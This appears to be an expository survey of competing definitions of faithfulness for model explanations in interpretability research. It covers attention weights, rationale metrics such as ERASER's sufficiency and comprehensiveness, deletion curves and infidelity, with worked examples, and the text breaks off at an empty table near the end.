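# Faithfulness of explanations in interpretability research: competing definitions and what evaluations measure

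## Kinds of explanation and the meaning of "faithful"

Interpretability, which many authors also call explainability, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe how models work in terms people can understand. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of parameters, numbers that are gradually adjusted during training. People can't read the reasons for a decision from these numbers as they can from a decision tree, where every branching point is a rule. Researchers therefore produce explanations, which are shorter and more legible accounts of why a model gave a particular output. They usually want an explanation to be faithful, which informally means that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. There is no agreed way to check this, and the many existing tests of faithfulness measure different things.

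A fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates the terms. The model is a language model, a network that produces text. Its input is a claim that ties the Rodney King riots to the most populous county in the USA, together with evidence that mentions Los Angeles County. Suppose it outputs the verdict that the evidence supports the claim. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the verdict has a probability too, and many tests of explanations measure changes in that probability as well as changes in the verdict.

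### Five forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and in the riots example the highest might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Researchers can compute these scores by deleting or masking a token and recording how much the output changes, or by taking the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the input. They can also average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, which gives its Shapley value. But a score for a single word cannot represent a link between phrases. For example, "Los Angeles County" matters in the evidence because it corresponds to a phrase in the claim. Sun therefore also studies explanations that score pairs of words or phrases.

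A rationale selects a subset of the input as the part that mattered, without assigning scores. In this example, it might select "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". An attribution becomes a rationale if you keep only the tokens with the highest scores, and Sun treats both as "highlight explanations". Some authors also use "rationale" for an explanation in free prose, so the meaning depends on the paper.

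A circuit is a subset of the network's internal components that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. Work on circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes as identifying the parts of a neural network that have a particular responsibility, such as a collection of neurons that copies content in a text-generating model. A circuit explanation of the fact-checking verdict might name a few dozen components that compare the county in the evidence with the county in the claim, and would imply that the rest of the network contributes little.

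A self-explanation is an account in ordinary language that the model gives of its own output. Asked for its reasons, the model in the example might write that the riots broke out in Los Angeles County and that no American county has more inhabitants. Often the answer comes first and the explanation after it. With $x$ for the input, $\hat y$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation, the procedure is

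$$\hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat y),$$

where $\sim$ means that the model draws its text from the probability distribution on the right. By the time $z$ exists, the answer is fixed. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the same information shapes both steps, and Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the pathways for answer and explanation may not even share parameters.

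In a chain of thought the reasoning comes before the answer. The model writes that the riots took place in Los Angeles, that Los Angeles lies in the county of the same name and that this county is the most populous, and only then gives its verdict. With $r$ for the written reasoning,

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid x, r).$$

Researchers introduced the technique mainly to improve answers on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, rather than to explain them. Because $\hat y$ is conditioned on the written steps $r$, those steps can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But $\hat y$ is also conditioned on the question $x$, so the answer may depend on the question alone.

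### Faithful and plausible

Later work usually cites the definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP). Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

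Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction of recidivism (whether a defendant will offend again) and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The explanation might list earlier convictions when the model in fact relied on the defendant's neighbourhood. The judge would find the list sensible and trust the prediction more, whereas an obviously bad explanation would have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a setting.

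An explanation can be faithful or convincing without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates this with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody because nobody could follow it. If a researcher instead asked the intended readers which features they would use to decide, and gave them their own answers as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing even though it had no connection with the model.

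An explanation that looks odd may still be faithful. Lyu and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and an explanation according to which it relies mainly on words like "the" and "a". The explanation may be wrong, or the model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data, in which case the odd explanation is correct and useful. Readers cannot tell which is true by judging whether the explanation seems reasonable. For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want evaluators to keep human judgements of quality out of tests of faithfulness. Agreement between an explanation and the words that human annotators marked as important is evidence of plausibility only.

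Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whose work Lyu and colleagues recount, demonstrated this problem with attention weights. These weights control how much each part of the input feeds into a later step of a network, and many people had read them as a feature attribution. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on gendered words such as "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Users who looked at the weights could have judged the model free of bias and safe to deploy.

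Faithfulness is distinct from plausibility, but its definition remains vague because it relies on the phrase "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Lyu and colleagues call the definition a loose description, which authors fill in case by case through whatever metric they use. Even brief paraphrases differ. Madsen and colleagues gloss "faithful" in their abstract as true to the model's behaviour and in their introduction as accurately reflecting the model's logic. On an ordinary reading, behaviour is which outputs go with which inputs and logic is how the model gets from one to the other, so an explanation could be right about the behaviour but wrong about the logic.

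### Fidelity, faithfulness and a misplaced citation

The word "fidelity" has a more exact meaning, at least in one part of the field. Researchers who extract rules from an opaque model replace it with a surrogate, a decision tree or a list of if-then rules that people can read. The surrogate is itself a model, so one can run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree. If $f$ is the original model, $g$ the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the test inputs, then

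$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The correct answers do not enter into it. A surrogate that repeats all of the original's mistakes has perfect fidelity. The formula is also silent on how $g$ arrives at its outputs, so a high score settles the question of behaviour for the inputs tested and leaves the question of logic open.

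LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, applied the idea to single predictions. It makes many variants of one input, for instance by deleting words, records the model's output on each and fits a simple surrogate model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The surrogate needs only local fidelity, which means it must match the model near that input but may be useless elsewhere. Its coefficients then serve as a feature attribution. Agreement between the two models' outputs is thus used to support claims about which words mattered, but it supports them imperfectly. If two words happen to be deleted only together, the surrogate can divide the weight between them in any proportion and match the model equally well.

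Today the terms overlap. Lyu and colleagues give "fidelity" and "reliability" as other names for faithfulness. In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg list more terms from the literature, including accountability, descriptive accuracy, transparency, robustness and trustworthiness, and present some of these as related notions rather than exact synonyms. Robustness, for example, differs from faithfulness because it means that an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues quote a 2017 House of Lords review, which found that its expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in varying ways, sometimes interchangeably.

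The same footnote offers an origin for the term. To the best of their knowledge, Jacovi and Goldberg write, Harrington and colleagues coined "faithful interpretability" in 1985, and Ribeiro and colleagues reinforced it. But their reference list gives the 1985 work as *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a volume about a mathematical logician. Logicians do have a notion of faithful interpretability, and it is a relation between formal theories. Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy*, define an interpretation of a theory $U$ in a theory $V$ as a translation $\tau$ that carries theorems to theorems: for every sentence $A$ in the language of $U$,

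$$U \vdash A \;\Rightarrow\; V \vdash A^{\tau},$$

where $\vdash$ stands for "proves" and $A^{\tau}$ is the translation of $A$. In logicians' standard usage the interpretation is faithful if the arrow also runs the other way, so that $V$ proves the translation of a sentence only when $U$ proves the sentence itself. The textbook translation of arithmetic into set theory fails this condition. Set theory proves the translated statement that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove that about itself.

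Friedman proved a theorem about when faithful interpretations exist. As Visser (2018) states it in *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle*, if a consistent theory with finitely many axioms is "sequential" (roughly, able to code finite sequences of its own objects) and interprets a recursively enumerable theory (one whose theorems a computer program could list), then it also interprets that theory faithfully. The theorem does not involve prediction or explanation, so Friedman was most likely credited because the two words matched.

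Later authors have repeated the citation. Lyu and colleagues cite the 1985 volume twice beside their definition of faithfulness, and Parcalabescu and Frank, in an appendix, list it first among three sources for the definition they adopt. None of their results depends on the citation, but anyone who follows it looking for an older and stricter definition of a faithful explanation will find mathematical logic instead, so the informal wording of 2020 has to be judged on its own.

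### Five narrower properties

To test faithfulness, researchers have to replace that wording with something measurable, and their replacements differ even for a single piece of text. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with a toy question that asks whether 3! (three factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. The model writes out its reasoning and answers 6. When the question includes a suggestion that the answer is 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers 3 without mentioning the suggestion, so the written reasoning omits an influence on the answer. In a different test, the evaluator changes the reasoning to read 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, and the model still answers 6, which shows that the answer did not depend on the written step.

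Reasoning can fail one of these tests and pass the other. The model that followed the suggestion may have derived its answer from the line "3! = 3", and changing that line might have changed the answer. The model would then have relied on its stated reasoning, but that reasoning would still not explain why the line was there. Researchers measure at least five such properties under the name "faithfulness".

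| Narrower property | What the evaluator does | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the inputs that matter | Removes the marked words, or keeps only those words, and runs the model again | The output barely moves without the marked words, or changes when only they remain |
| Isolating a circuit that reproduces the output | Ablates (removes or overwrites) the components outside the circuit | The circuit alone gives a different output |
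| Helping an observer predict the model | Shows someone the explanation and asks what the model will answer on altered inputs | The observer predicts no better than without the explanation |
| Disclosing an influence | Plants a cue that changes the answer, then reads the written reasoning | The reasoning does not mention the cue |
| Depending on a written chain of reasoning | Cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake, then asks for the answer | The answer stays the same |

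## Faithfulness as a true account of the model's reasoning

None of the five properties in the table quite matches the 2020 definition taken literally. On the strict view, an explanation is evidence about why a model produced an output, so it has to match the process that produced it. Lyu and colleagues hold that an unfaithful explanation does not count as an explanation. They also distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), whom they cite, found that language models encode features such as tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task. Finding that a model encodes tense therefore doesn't show that any prediction depended on it.

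Nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to score against, except in artificial tasks where a researcher has planted the only useful clue. Because the decision process is not directly observable, as Sun notes, researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions.

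### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use and found three assumptions that the tests rely on. They spelled out these assumptions so that others could dispute them, and they don't endorse all three.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. With $f$ and $g$ for the models and $R(f)$ and $R(g)$ for their reasoning,

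$$f(x) = g(x)\ \text{for all } x \iff R(f) = R(g).$$

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two corollaries. The first is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The second is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Fidelity scores are based on this second corollary. When an explanation can't be run, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed asking people to predict the model's decision from the explanation and the input.

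Lyu and colleagues object that sorting algorithms can do the same job in different ways. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and combines them. Both return the same list for every input, but accurate accounts of them would differ, so a method that described both correctly would count as unfaithful under the first corollary.

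The sorting example shows only that matching predictions don't imply matching reasoning. The converse is much safer, since two deterministic models that carry out the same process cannot disagree. The corollary about fidelity relies only on this converse, so a surrogate that disagrees with the model does misdescribe it somewhere. But anyone who treats a high fidelity score as evidence about the model's reasoning is inferring matching reasoning from matching predictions, which the sorting example shows is invalid.

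Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice of how a surrogate can misrepresent a model's reasoning. Rudin observes that most models of recidivism use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict arrests from race and still match the model fairly well. It would then attribute a prediction to the defendant being black, even though race is not one of the model's inputs. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin argues that the linear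 model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs, and tests of robustness rely on this. For example, Kindermans and colleagues (2019) proposed adding a constant shift to the inputs and checking whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same.

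Lyu and colleagues object that similar inputs need not have similar explanations. They imagine two pictures of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. If a classifier recognised one cat by its body and the other by its ears, a faithful explanation would have to differ between the pictures. They also cite Ju and colleagues (2022), who found that real models can give similar texts the same label for different reasons. An explanation that changes between similar inputs may therefore accurately describe a model whose reasoning also changes. Similarity is also hard to judge for text, because two near-synonyms may be far apart in the model's internal representation.

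The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which are feature attributions that shade each word by its score, can be faithful only if something like this is true. Erasure tests, which delete the highest-scoring words and record the change in output, also depend on it. The assumption fails when words interact. In the review "not bad", for example, "bad" helps make the review positive, but if you delete "not", it makes the review negative, so no single score for "bad" can capture its effect.

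### The attention dispute

All of this came to a head over attention weights. The models in question were mostly bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 and mix these states into a single vector, from which the last layer computes the prediction:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha),$$

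where $\theta$ stands for the last layer's parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights were faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word in turn. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. For newsgroup posts, it was only about 0.1. With a simpler model that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect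 that the recurrent network causes the low correlations, because each hidden state already carries information from other words, so a large weight on the hidden state at "waste" is not simply a weight on that word.

They next kept the rest of the trained model fixed and overwrote the weights. First they shuffled them at random, 100 times per text, and found many texts where a few words held most of the weight but shuffling made little difference. Then they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ that were as far as possible from the originals $\hat\alpha$ but left the prediction almost unchanged. In the simplest form, the search is

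$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are and cannot exceed about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of class probabilities. The search allowed a TVD of at most $\epsilon$ from the original prediction, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the model's score was 0.01. The search found weights that were highest on "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, most clearly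 for the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but criticize Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. The component that computes the weights is trained with the rest of the network, so replacing them at will changes the model being studied. The search also had a lot of freedom because it ran separately for each film review and could adjust the weight on every token to preserve a single output. An average review has 179 tokens. Jain and Wallace therefore did not show that any trained model would produce such weights, and they acknowledge that the attention component might rate them as unlikely. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the demand that an explanation be unique. In their view, attention offers an explanation, and the existence of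 another does not make it false.

They first tested whether attention matters to these tasks at all. They froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally and measured F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so manipulating attention there proves little either way. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between runs, so the weights that Jain and Wallace found seem less unusual.

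They then trained a whole adversarial model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original model, $b$, while spreading its attention differently. For each text the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where KL is another measure of divergence and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards different weights. One such model scored 0.905 on film reviews, against 0.902 for the original, with an average JSD of 0.615. That is close to the maximum, and a stronger result than one would expect from Lyu and colleagues' summary, according to which training seldom reached such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter do concede that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful account.

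Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining defence is a diagnostic test that puts the attention weights into a simpler network, which sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's, so the original weights do pick out useful words. But the test measures which words are informative about the task, while the strict view concerns how the model reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe it as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model.

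Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace used the prediction assumption, because they gave different explanations of the same decision on the same text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because they wanted a second complete model with the same predictions and different explanations. Each test shares its assumption's weakness. Moving the weight from "waste" to "was" changes the calculation, so each heat map could be right about a different calculation. The trained adversary may also reach its predictions by a different method, as merge sort does, and if so its heat map should differ. This objection is harder to make against the model that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of gendered words, because the researchers knew that the prediction depended on words with almost no attention.

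The dispute over attention continues. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that most of the evidence came from classifying single texts, whereas translation models get much worse when their attention is uniform. They also report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues (2020) that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while holding the rest of the network constant. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training did not produce different attention weights on question answering and inference tasks. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, claim that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken and that a component they call "efficient attention" has a causal role in predictions.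 *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over sentences to explain its own model and describes Jain and Wallace's work as rebutted, which is too strong given how much Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded.

### Guidelines for evaluators and the case for interpretable models

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgements of quality is still in use. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, cites it in setting up a clinical evaluation. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask evaluators to state which property they are measuring, and they exclude gold labels, the correct answers that people have supplied for a dataset. A good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but a test that relies on correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done.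 For similar reasons, they do not accept users' better performance with an explanation as evidence that it is faithful.

Their remaining guideline is not to trust the label "inherently interpretable", and here they disagree with Rudin. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model's computation completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong can never rely on it. Rudin prefers to call such explanations summaries of predictions, and wants high-stakes decisions to use models that people can follow directly. Rudin also disputes the usual objection that these models are less accurate, reporting that three rules about age and past crimes predict recidivism as accurately as COMPAS,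 which uses more than 130 factors.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is a claim that someone has to verify with the same tests as any other explanation. They point to attention, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until the dispute cast doubt on it. The reply is a fair warning against trusting the label, but it barely applies to Rudin's own example. A reader can follow a model with three rules directly, so there is no separate account that could be unfaithful to the computation. The reply is stronger against neural networks in which one readable part, such as an attention layer, is surrounded by unreadable parts.

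### Degrees of faithfulness

Rudin, like Jacovi and Goldberg, starts from the premise that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it must deviate from the model's reasoning. Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models where the stakes are high, while Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is useless because every method will fail it. By 2020, researchers were repeatedly proposing methods that others then refuted with counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely without establishing which methods were good enough to use.

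They argue instead for grading faithfulness by degree, and suggest two ways to do it. One is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might be reliable for the sentiment of film reviews and unreliable for question answering. The other is to grade it for regions of the input space, or even for single inputs. Unlike a single average, this would address Rudin's worry about the 10%, because users could see where errors are likely and so when to rely on the method.

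Neither proposal includes a formula, which Jacovi and Goldberg leave as a challenge to the field. Finding one is hard because a degree of faithfulness has to be a degree of something measurable, and the available measures depend on the problematic assumptions discussed above. Parcalabescu and Frank go further and argue that tests which compare only a model's outputs measure its self-consistency rather than its faithfulness.

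### What readers take an explanation to mean

Later in 2020 the same two authors turned on the definition itself. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their example is a kind of model that many researchers considered faithful by construction. It has a selector $m_s$, which marks part of the text, and a predictor $m_p$, which sees only the marked part:

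$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x) \odot x\big),$$

where $m_s(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each word, and $\odot$ removes the words marked zero. Since the predictor has no other input, the highlight does show what the prediction was made from. Yet it can still mislead.

The selector might compute the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, for instance by choosing words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another. The predictor could then use the positions and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision using only the pattern of ones and zeros that marks which words were selected. For one design, the classifier scored 69 on film reviews, where guessing scores 50. For another design it scored 54, and on some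 other datasets the results were barely above chance. They add that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern, only that nothing in the design prevents it.

They call another failure the dominant selector. Suppose a review praises a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short, and the model wrongly classifies it as negative. The selector may have chosen "negative" because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, and then marked only "disappointed", a word it has learned will lead the predictor to the same label. The predictor received only that word, but the decision came from "Iran", and anyone reading the highlight would think the model had made an innocent mistake. More plausible highlights would make this worse, since "disappointed" is already the more convincing of the two reasons.

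Jacovi and Goldberg use a distinction from social science to explain what has gone wrong. Causal attribution describes the steps that led to a decision, and they now define faithfulness as describing these steps accurately. Social attribution is the intent that people read into the steps. For example, someone who sees a highlight may take it for a summary the model made before deciding, or for evidence supporting a decision it had already made. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it describes the steps accurately and the model behaves as readers will infer from it. Readers' expectations determine what an explanation claims, but whether the claim is true still depends on the model, so this definition doesn't bring back human judgement of quality.

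Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor first makes its prediction $\hat y = m_p(x)$ from the whole text, and the selector must then find a highlight $h$ for which $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat y$. The selector can no longer cause the decision, and the last step checks that the highlighted words alone are enough to produce it. But a highlight can pass this check without containing the reason for the decision. In the film review, the predictor might classify the whole text as negative because of "Iran" but also classify "disappointed" alone as negative, in which case "disappointed" would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such a highlight need not contain everything that influenced the decision. It is faithful as evidence that supports the decision, but a reader who takes it as the reason for the decision will be wrong.

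## Faithfulness as naming the inputs that matter

On this view, an explanation is faithful if it names the inputs that matter, and evaluators find out which inputs matter by changing them. If a review got its label because of the word "disappointed", the model should be less sure of that label once the word is removed. Anyone can change the inputs, so this test doesn't require looking inside the model. The check in Jacovi and Goldberg's redesigned model, which reruns the predictor on the highlighted words alone, doesn't require it either.

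This is a weaker property than being a true account of the model's reasoning, but it is much easier to test. Evaluators don't need human judgements or gold labels. They only have to run the model, so they can test one whose owner won't reveal its parameters. For some purposes, an accurate list of the inputs that mattered is enough. American lenders who turn down an application have to state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these statements of reasons as their case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

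Even a list of inputs can be read in more than one way. Shanklin and colleagues point out that highlighting some words can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would support the prediction without the rest of the text. A feature attribution is more ambiguous still, because its numbers might predict how far the score will move, only rank the inputs, or only identify the top few. The standard measures differ in which of these readings they test.

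### Keeping the marked words and deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two readings of a highlight into two measures. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its own original output on the text $x$. If $R$ is the rationale, $x_R$ is the text with everything else deleted, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text with the rationale deleted. Then

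$$\text{sufficiency gap}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

Deleting a comprehensive rationale should lower the score a lot, so a larger drop is better. Keeping only a sufficient rationale should lower it only slightly, so a smaller drop is better. DeYoung and colleagues call this second drop "sufficiency", which is confusing because a lower value means the rationale is more sufficient.

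A small example shows how the two can conflict. Imagine a classifier of film reviews that responds to three words, A ("superb"), B ("wonderful") and C ("funny"). Either A or B adds 0.6 to the score for "positive", and having both adds no more than having one. C adds another 0.3:

$$s = 0.6\cdot\mathbf{1}[A \text{ or } B] + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[C].$$

A review with all three words scores 0.9, and the possible rationales compare as follows.

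| Rationale | Score with only these words | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

{A} is the better one-word rationale by sufficiency, but {C} is better by comprehensiveness. Neither result is wrong. "Superb" alone would support most of the score, but the review doesn't need it because "wonderful" can replace it. "Funny" supports less of the score, but no other word in the review can replace it. The measures also disagree about the two-word rationales, since {A, C} has the smaller sufficiency gap and {A, B} has the higher comprehensiveness. A claim that one of these highlights is more faithful than another should therefore specify whether the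 highlighted words are meant to be sufficient for the score or necessary to it.

In the last row of the table, marking the entire text gives the best result on both measures even though it explains nothing, so evaluators have to control the length of a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring tokens from each attribution, and set their number to the average that human annotators marked in that dataset. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares single tokens with pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, and adjusts the cut-off so that every type of explanation changes the same number of tokens.

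That framework also counts changed predictions instead of drops in probability. Suppose the film classifier predicts "positive" whenever the score is above 0.5. Deleting "funny" leaves the score at 0.6 and the prediction unchanged, so {C} gets no credit for comprehensiveness. Counting changed predictions is appropriate if the explanation is about the decision, but it misses inputs that only made the model more confident.

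### Deletion curves

A single cut-off is arbitrary, and one way round this is to try several. Samek and colleagues developed a procedure of this kind for images. They divided each picture into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the regions by their attribution, and overwrote them with random values, starting with the highest. The score falls as more of the picture disappears, and a good ranking should make it fall early. With $x_{\setminus k}$ for the input after the top $k$ regions have gone and $L$ for the number of steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop,

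$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus k})\big],$$

averaged also over the random values. It depends only on the order of the attributions and ignores their size.

In the film example, deleting C, then A, then B produces drops of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.375. The order A, B, C also averages 0.375, while A, C, B averages 0.3 and ranks worst of the three. An evaluator can instead start from an empty text and restore the words in order. The average gap is then 0.3 for A, C, B and 0.375 for the other two, so A, C, B ranks best. Averaging over cut-offs avoids choosing an arbitrary length, but the evaluator must still choose between deleting and keeping words.

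DeYoung and colleagues adapted the idea to text by averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also tested random scores as a baseline, because the values depend on the model and are hard to interpret without one. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention weights and 0.034 for random scores. The sufficiency gap was 0.014 for LIME and 0.122 for both attention and random scores. On film reviews, attention did clearly better than random scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against 0.058 and a sufficiency gap of 0.097 against 0.330. On this evidence, the value of attention as an explanation varies from task to task, much as it did in the dispute between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other.

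LIME did particularly well across these datasets, which is unsurprising because LIME and the test both work by deleting words. The result shows that LIME predicts the effects of deletion well. It supports LIME as an account of the model's reasoning only to the extent that the effects of deletion reflect that reasoning.

DeYoung and colleagues call their measures a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. They did not apply the measures to models with a separate selector and predictor, which they regarded as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg published their counterexamples the following year.

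### Predicting the size of the change

Deletion curves use an attribution only as a ranking. If its numbers are supposed to mean something, they should predict how far the score will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error of this prediction. Let $\phi$ be the list of attributions and $I$ the amount that the evaluator subtracts from each input. The infidelity of $\phi$ is

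$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over the perturbations that the evaluator has chosen. For words that are either present or absent, $\phi \cdot I$ is the sum of the attributions of the deleted words, and the bracket after it is the actual drop in the score. Lower values are better.

There are several reasonable ways to attribute the film review's score to its three words. One is to delete each word by itself and measure the drop in score, which gives (0, 0, 0.3). Another is to use Shapley values, which average how much each word adds to the score over every order in which the words could be added. "Superb" adds 0.6 if it is added before "wonderful" and nothing if it is added after, so both words get 0.3. "Funny" also gets 0.3 because it adds that much in any order.

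| Attribution (A, B, C) | Error when words go singly | Error when words go in pairs | Error when all three go |
|---|---|---|---|
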